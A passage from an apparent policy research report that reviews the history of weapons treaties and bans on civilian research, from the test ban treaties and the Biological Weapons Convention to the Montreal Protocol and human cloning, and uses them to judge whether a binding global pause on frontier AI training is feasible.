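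France and China refused to sign the treaty, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The two superpowers obeyed the ban but did not slow their weapons development. Kennedy had won the support of the American military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and underground testing continued for three decades. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. A cap on the size of AI training runs could have a similar flaw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that AI would keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms.

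Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened the campaign for a complete ban by ending the most visible kind of test. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 without reaching an agreement, and a larger group of countries, including China, began new talks in 1994. Those talks led to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 but has never taken effect because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it first. The US Senate voted it down 51 to 48 in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

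Yet the leading powers did stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and these voluntary halts lasted for decades. A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions, even though the treaty banning them is not yet in force. A forecast based only on the treaty's legal status would therefore miss how much governments had changed their behavior. But a forecast also has to account for the fact that any of these governments could resume testing without breaking a treaty in force.

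The two test bans have separate rows in the table below because the talks that produced the second treaty began three decades after the first treaty and included China. Someone could also argue that both bans belong to a single attempt that began in 1955.

### Bombs in orbit, and bombs in more countries

A month after the Moscow signing, the Soviet Union told the United Nations that it was ready to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put them there, and the Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967, made this binding. The treaty took effect that October with both superpowers as parties, and China joined in 1983.

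The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite before launch. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this because a bomb in orbit had few advantages over a missile on the ground. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing one, but American officials decided that this was not a violation. The ban has lasted, though in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

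Both superpowers worried much more about the bomb spreading to other countries. Ireland proposed a treaty against this spread at the United Nations in 1958. France tested a bomb in 1960, and in March 1963 Kennedy said the United States might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970.

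The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars only some of its members from developing nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority in the Baruch Plan. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to negotiate about disarmament and not to give their weapons to others, but they could keep building them. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

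The treaty should be recorded as "partly" on the question of who was bound. It has prevented far more weapons programmes than it has failed to prevent, but an AI agreement modelled on it would let the United States and China keep training while everyone else stopped, which is nearly the opposite of a global AI pause.

States without nuclear weapons eventually tried to ban them for everyone. Formal discussions at the United Nations in 2016 led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in July 2017. It opened for signature that September and took effect in January 2021. Its terms are the most complete of any nuclear ban, covering development, testing, possession and use. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined, so the treaty has not stopped work on any warheads.

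### Biological and chemical weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme, and the military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty that July. Earlier negotiations had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union at first objected to splitting them, but dropped its objection in 1971.

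Washington and Moscow then negotiated the final wording. They kept the ban on developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. France and China did not join until 1984.

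At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight were standby factories, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, attributes the expansion to newly discovered biotechnologies. The field was about to become much more powerful when the superpowers agreed not to develop weapons from it.

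The full scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme became clear only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. No inspector had found any of it. British and American officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia agreed to open its military sites, but negotiations over access broke down in 1996, and three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

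For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, American intelligence used a double agent to feed Moscow the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. This may have made matters worse. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the story did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. However, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of an earlier book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, suggests that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Without inspections, neither government had an agreed way to check such a story.

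The convention passes the ten-year test because the United States and the Soviet Union were both parties from the start and neither openly left. The coding scheme records secret violations only in a note, so the result is generous for a treaty that the Soviet Union broke on an industrial scale. An AI agreement that likewise had no monitoring would count as a global AI pause only if each government at least set penalties for its own developers.

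The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. A working group is trying again before a conference in 2027, but at the start of September 2026 it had only five negotiating days left to settle verification and six other subjects, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

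The ban on chemical weapons took much longer. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons in 1969, and negotiations over the chemical half lasted more than two decades. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, including the killing of thousands of Kurds at Halabja in 1988, made the subject urgent, and the end of the Cold War made inspections possible. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It took effect on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States and China ratified it. Russia ratified it that November. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying.

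The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and its own inspectors can visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The ban's weak point is undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared 26 sites, but the Assad government kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors now want to visit more than 100 other sites that may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Still, the ban has bound the states with the largest arsenals for well over ten years, and they gave up weapons they already had. By then, military chemistry was no longer advancing quickly, and nuclear powers did not depend on gas for their defence.

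### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a ring of interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American planners feared an expensive arms race in which each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. They also feared that a country with strong defences might be tempted to strike first. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was not.

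Soviet leaders changed their minds within about a year, but their invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks until November 1969. By then the United States had its own system to trade away. Earlier that year, the vice president had broken a 50–50 Senate tie over its funding. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, and it took effect on 3 October.

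The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to protect two areas each, with no more than 100 interceptors at each area. A 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States chose to protect a missile field in North Dakota. The day after the American system became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down.

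Besides limiting numbers, the treaty forbade both countries to develop or test interceptor systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. For those systems it was a development ban, although Scharre and Lamberth do not class it as one in their table. It applied to the only two countries with a serious programme. Laboratory research remained legal, partly because neither side could have checked on it.

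The parties verified compliance through "national technical means", mostly spy satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's. A joint commission handled complaints. This worked reasonably well for objects as big as radars. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

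The United States also strained the treaty. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Two years later his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space weapons if they used new physical principles. Congress refused to fund tests that violated the traditional interpretation, and Bill Clinton's administration later officially returned to it.

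The treaty ended because Americans came to fear different countries. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and supporters of missile defence argued that an agreement with Moscow should not leave the United States open to attack by others. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did little in response beyond abandoning another arms treaty that had never taken effect.

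The treaty bound two rivals for almost 30 years and ended through a legal withdrawal. Either party could leave without the other's consent if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Finke would put a similar exit in an AI agreement but recommends four months' notice instead of six, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. If one side announced its departure on the first day, four months' notice might make the pause too short to meet this forecast's minimum duration. Six months would be enough, provided that side obeyed the rules until it left.

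### Lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons

Blinding lasers are a rare case of a weapon that governments banned before any army had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and government experts began formal talks in 1994. In October 1995, governments adopted the ban as a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering. The treaty's other protocols deal with mines and incendiary weapons, among other things. The laser protocol took effect in July 1998.

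None of the three leading military powers was bound on that day. China accepted the protocol later in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, although the Pentagon had renounced such weapons in 1995. Read strictly, the protocol narrowly fails the ten-year test because the United States ratified it late. Coding it as a success seems fairer, since all three had given up the weapon in practice. The protocol covers only use and transfer, with no verification, and armies lost very little because they could keep lasers for range-finding and for dazzling enemy sensors.

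Landmines were a much older and more useful weapon. By the early 1990s they were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, and a coalition of charities was campaigning for a total ban. Talks under the 1980 convention produced only modest limits in May 1996. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, without its requirement that every government agree. They signed the treaty in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999.

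The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. More than 150 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, reporting on their own progress each year. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia had left by the end of February 2026: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. The treaty achieved a lot as humanitarian policy, but it fails as a precedent for binding a technology's leading developers, because it never bound them.

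Talks on autonomous weapons have so far made less progress than either. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Discussions under the 1980 convention began in 2014, and its consensus rule lets any of its 128 members block a decision.

The latest chance to regulate autonomous weapons came at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had settled elements of a possible agreement but not whether it should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 supported binding rules fairly soon.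 The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

The delegates reached a compromise on autonomous weapons early on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to write an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. Both assessments are right. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations, but that did not change the outcome. The case counts as an attempt that has produced no ban in force after twelve years, though it could still succeed.

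### What each ban restricted

Few of these measures stopped the leading developers from building better weapons. The two test bans restricted experiments, and the bans on orbiting bombs and blinding lasers restricted where or how states could use a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped development in countries that did not yet have the bomb. The landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear treaty forbid their members from developing the weapons at all, but the leading powers have not joined.

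Only three of these treaties forbade the leading states to develop a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered a mature technology. The Biological Weapons Convention covered a young one, but the United States had already ended its program by choice, and the Soviet Union continued its own. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered certain types of interceptor, while research continued. Only the Baruch Plan would have required the leading state to stop building a weapon it considered decisive, with its main rival bound by the same rules and subject to outside inspection, and it was never adopted.

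In the table, "never" means that a measure had not taken effect by 6 December 2026. The entries on value and pace describe conditions in the year the measure was proposed, and another coder could reasonably code several of them differently.

| Case | Proposed / signed / in force | Leading developers bound at the start | Verification | Valuable / fast-moving | Held for ten years | What it restricted |
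|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 / never / never | No | International ownership and inspections (planned) | Yes / yes | Never in force | Weapons development (planned) |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1955 / 1963 / 1963 | Yes; France and China stayed out | Each state's own detectors | Yes / yes | Yes | Testing, except underground |
| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1963 / 1967 / 1967 | Yes | Each state's own tracking | Little / yes | Yes | Placement in orbit |
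| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 / 1968 / 1970 | Partly; they kept their weapons | Inspections in states without the bomb | Yes / yes | Yes | Development and possession by states without the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 / 1972 / 1975 | Yes | None | Disputed / yes | Yes, with a secret Soviet violation | Development and possession |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 / 1972 / 1972 | Yes | Satellites and a joint commission | Yes / yes | Yes; ended in 2002 | Deployment, and development of some types |
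| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 / 1993 / 1997 | Partly; fully within seven months | Inspections | Some / no | Yes, with violations | Development, possession and use |
| Blinding laser protocol | 1994 / 1995 / 1998 | No; all three joined by 2009 | None | Little / yes | Yes, on a lenient reading | Use and transfer |
| Landmine treaty | 1996 / 1997 / 1999 | No | Members' own reports | Some / no | No; never bound the leaders | Development, possession and use, for members |
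| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1994 / 1996 / never | No; voluntary halts instead | Global monitoring network | Yes / no | Never in force | All testing |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2016 / 2017 / 2021 | No | Existing nuclear inspections | Yes / no | No; never bound the leaders | Development, possession and use, for members |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 2014 / never / never | No | None agreed | Yes / yes | Never in force | Nothing yet |

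## The record of bans on civilian technology and research

An AI pause would stop companies with products to sell and researchers with experiments to run. Arms control offers little evidence about how either group responds when asked to stop, so nine attempts to halt civilian technology or research are a better guide.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, wanted to know whether genes from a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous would work inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, microbiologists urged him to drop the experiment. He did so early in 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010).

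Joining DNA soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to other fragments, and someone in the audience remarked that scientists could now put together any DNA they wanted. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose small group met for a day in April 1974 and decided to ask for a halt.

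On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the second would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter advised against putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria lightly, but did not ask anyone to stop this work, which was a much larger field. The signatories admitted that they had little data on the dangers and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

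The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments had no legal force, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the listed experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred experiments. But nobody inspected laboratories, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, so "universally" can only describe laboratories that worked openly.

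In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some of the scientists feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent. Others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the discussion changed direction when someone suggested ranking experiments by risk and matching precautions to the risk. Sydney Brenner also proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

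The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most of the work to go ahead under precautions that ranged from lab coats and a rule against eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and filtered air. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

American researchers then waited for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their main funder, to turn the statement into guidelines. The first draft was so lax that 48 biologists signed a protest. By the time NIH issued the final version in mid-1976, its director had been warned that scientists were close to mutiny. The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or almost two years if it ended with the guidelines.

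NIH had no legal power to regulate research, but it could withhold funding. Congress considered several bills and passed none, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. Researchers who followed NIH's rules lost time and had to pay for safer laboratories. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on one. After a few years without an accident, NIH relaxed the rules.

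The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best example of leading developers pausing their own work, and it lasted longer than the six months a global AI pause would need to last. It would not have met the working definition, because nothing about it was binding in the United States. It was also narrow and came before anyone had a product. The Asilomar statement noted that the technique had no practical applications yet.

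### Gain-of-function research

In the most controversial kind of gain-of-function research, virologists deliberately make viruses more dangerous to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2012 two groups reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Akst notes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed. The researchers had planned to stop for only 60 days.

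The American government imposed a broader pause on 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories. The pause stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. According to answers the government published that November, work under contract had to stop, while the government asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could grant exceptions for urgent work. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries.

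Officials expected the US pause on funding gain-of-function research to end within a year, but it lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December and replaced it with case-by-case review. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects that went through the new review. Two had lost their funding for this work in the 2014 pause and did not get it back until 2019. The government refused to fund the riskiest parts of the other two.

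The halt resumed on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". A milder policy had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the halt a standing prohibition on 20 July 2026. The prohibition applies to any pathogen, and researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. It still does not cover private research, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require legislation.

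Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold under the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as worrying that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

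### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. None exists, but a mirror bacterium might escape immune systems and natural predators, then spread without limit.

In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* against ever creating a mirror cell, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously hoped to create one, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research. Mint's opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says the moratorium has held so far.

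At the end of 2026, restraint on mirror biology is still mostly voluntary, and no government has passed a law against the research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments to prepare for regulation. The strictest rule is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

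Adamala and others made a real sacrifice by giving up a line of work, but the halt has hardly been tested. The scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could have made one by now anyway. The temptation to make one may grow as it becomes more feasible. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was increasing, BBC Science Focus reported. Some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a report from the research organisation RAND.

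### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful civilian ban. It nearly eliminated a family of chemicals that companies made in large quantities and customers liked.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, which made them ideal for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and for cleaning electronics. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. Companies easily found other propellants, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

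International talks began under the United Nations in 1982, and the Nordic countries proposed controls on CFCs the following year. The first result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but did not require cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that about a third or more of the ozone over their Antarctic stations was disappearing each spring. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect on 1 January 1989.

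How quickly the Montreal Protocol came about depends on the starting point. It was signed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, and it entered into force seven years after the first formal talks and more than fourteen years after the first scientific warning. Only the first two periods would fit in the 8.07 years before 2035, but formal talks on halting frontier AI have not started.

The protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. As evidence accumulated, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

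Substitutes made the CFC phase-out bearable. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if governments created the demand, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some users saved money. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million replacing CFC solvents in its factories and saved about $4 million. Still, a 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the total worldwide cost at $235 billion up to 2060, and the benefits at nearly twice that, without counting the lives saved.

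Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to restrict trade in products that contained them. A country that refused to join would therefore lose its export markets and eventually its suppliers. A fund set up in 1990 also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China and India joined over the next two years.

To keep the Montreal Protocol from starting without its most important members, the drafters allowed it to take effect only once states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. By January 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community had all done so.

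Under the ban on CFCs, governments report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public. This kind of verification works because anyone can sample the gas, but an AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

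Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The protocol easily passes the ten-year test, and it bound the leading producers by law. But CFCs were a mature product, dating from 1928, and the companies that gave them up could go on selling other refrigerants.

### Whales and driftnets

In 1972, a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for its member states, rejected the idea that year but adopted a moratorium in 1982 by 25 votes to 7. The moratorium took effect in the 1985–86 season. The commission promised to review it by 1990 and has never lifted it.

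Under the commission's rules, a member that objects to a decision is not bound by it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all objected, so the moratorium bound none of the leading whaling nations when it began. The Soviet Union stopped anyway in 1987. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. The moratorium greatly reduced the catch, though overhunting had already ruined much of the industry in the countries that complied.

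The moratorium on high-seas driftnet fishing has been violated less, although it has less legal force. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the open Pacific with nets up to 50 kilometres long, which also drowned dolphins, seabirds and turtles. The UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium in 1989 and in 1991 set a deadline of the end of 1992. Its resolutions are not binding, but the United States threatened trade sanctions, and all three fleets stopped on time. Hundreds of boats had to change their gear or leave the fishery. The moratorium has no end date, and patrols still catch occasional offenders.

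### Human cloning

The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off. Almost every government opposed creating cloned babies, which should have made a treaty easy to agree on.

The Council of Europe quickly adopted a ban on cloning human beings. In January 1998, 19 of its members signed the protocol, which took effect in 2001. Britain and Germany did not sign. In August 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide convention limited to reproductive cloning, meaning the creation of a cloned child.

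The talks failed over a different use of the same technique. Researchers hoped to make cloned embryos and take stem cells from them for medicine, without starting a pregnancy. The United States, Costa Rica and others believed this destroyed human life and wanted a single ban on both uses. Britain, China and Belgium, among others, wanted to protect the research. Neither side would accept a treaty on the part they agreed about. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of the subject.

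Governments eventually gave up on a convention. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that each government could interpret as it liked. The declaration was not binding, and Britain, which voted against it, said that its stem-cell research would continue.

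Countries banned human reproductive cloning mainly through national laws. Japan passed a ban in 2000 with prison terms of up to ten years. In November 2001 an English court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament made reproductive cloning a crime less than three weeks later. France banned it in 2004, with prison terms of up to thirty years. China prohibited it through health ministry rules in 2003 and made implanting a cloned embryo a crime in 2021.

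The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate split over research embryos, as the United Nations had. More than a dozen states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wanted to try would need its permission, which it has never given.

No one is known to have cloned a person. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have done it in 2002 but never produced evidence. Meanwhile the research that the treaty's opponents wanted to protect went ahead, and in 2013 American scientists derived stem cells from cloned human embryos.

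On a generous reading of the American rules, the leading states halted human cloning through separate national measures, which the working definition of a global AI pause would allow. But complying required giving up little. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have been reckless, and few people wanted a clone. The treaty is more useful to a forecaster. It failed despite nearly unanimous support for a narrow ban, because governments disagreed about what else to ban with it.

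### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting child and can affect later generations. Scientists began calling for a halt in 2015, when Chinese researchers first edited human embryos in the laboratory. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos at that stage, but did not call for a ban.

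In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, proposed a global moratorium, perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it, and in 2025 several scientific and industry bodies were still asking for a moratorium, now for ten years.

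As with cloning, national rules fill some of the gap. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Since December 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to implant one. The ban is a clause in an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. So far the restrictions have done patients little harm, since parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead. That may be changing, because American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

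### Geoengineering and ocean fertilisation

Adding iron to the sea makes plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2007 Planktos, an American company, planned to do this near the Galápagos and sell carbon credits. It ran out of money early in 2008 and blamed its critics. That May, the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was enough scientific evidence to justify it, except for small studies in coastal waters. In 2010 they extended the request to other geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small experiments.

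These decisions are not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. A stricter 2013 amendment to a marine dumping treaty has not taken effect because too few countries have accepted it. In 2012 an American entrepreneur's project put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada.

Large-scale geoengineering has still not happened, but the UN decisions may have contributed little to this. AI Impacts attributes it to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which inhibits the experiments that would have to come first. For example, Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after local opposition, although they had not planned to release any particles on that flight. They later abandoned the project.

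### Whether moratoria end quickly or last indefinitely

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes an indefinite pause, argued in 2023 that moratoria on technology are generally either lifted quickly or become indefinite bans. He listed the recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2014 funding pause as examples of the first outcome, and the moratoria on nuclear testing, human cloning and heritable genome editing as examples of the second. He also cited Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually abandoned nuclear power.

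Six of the nine cases can test Barnett's division, because each involved a temporary or reviewable halt that took effect at least ten years ago. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within two years and the gain-of-function pause after 38 months. The halts on whaling, driftnets and ocean fertilisation and the American clause on edited embryos are still formally in place. None of the six ended four to ten years after it began, so the division fits this very small sample fairly well.

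The details fit less well. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three times as long as planned, and the government brought back a stricter version eight years after lifting it. Some of the lasting halts never became binding international law. The driftnet moratorium is still a resolution, and the embryo clause needs a new vote every year. Barnett's example of nuclear testing leaves out the collapse of the voluntary 1958 halt in 1961, two years before the treaty.

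Barnett's claim also doesn't cover proposals that never took effect, such as the cloning treaty and the global moratorium on genome editing. It may help a forecaster estimate how long an AI pause would last, but not how likely one is to start. All six halts lasted at least six months, so the minimum duration in the working definition probably excludes few pauses. Binding the leading developers in the first place is much harder. Only the Montreal Protocol did that by international law for a product of great commercial value, and it left them free to develop replacements.

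The table uses the same coding scheme as the weapons table, with a column for whether each halt rested on law or custom. The 2014 funding pause and the 2026 prohibition count as one attempt.

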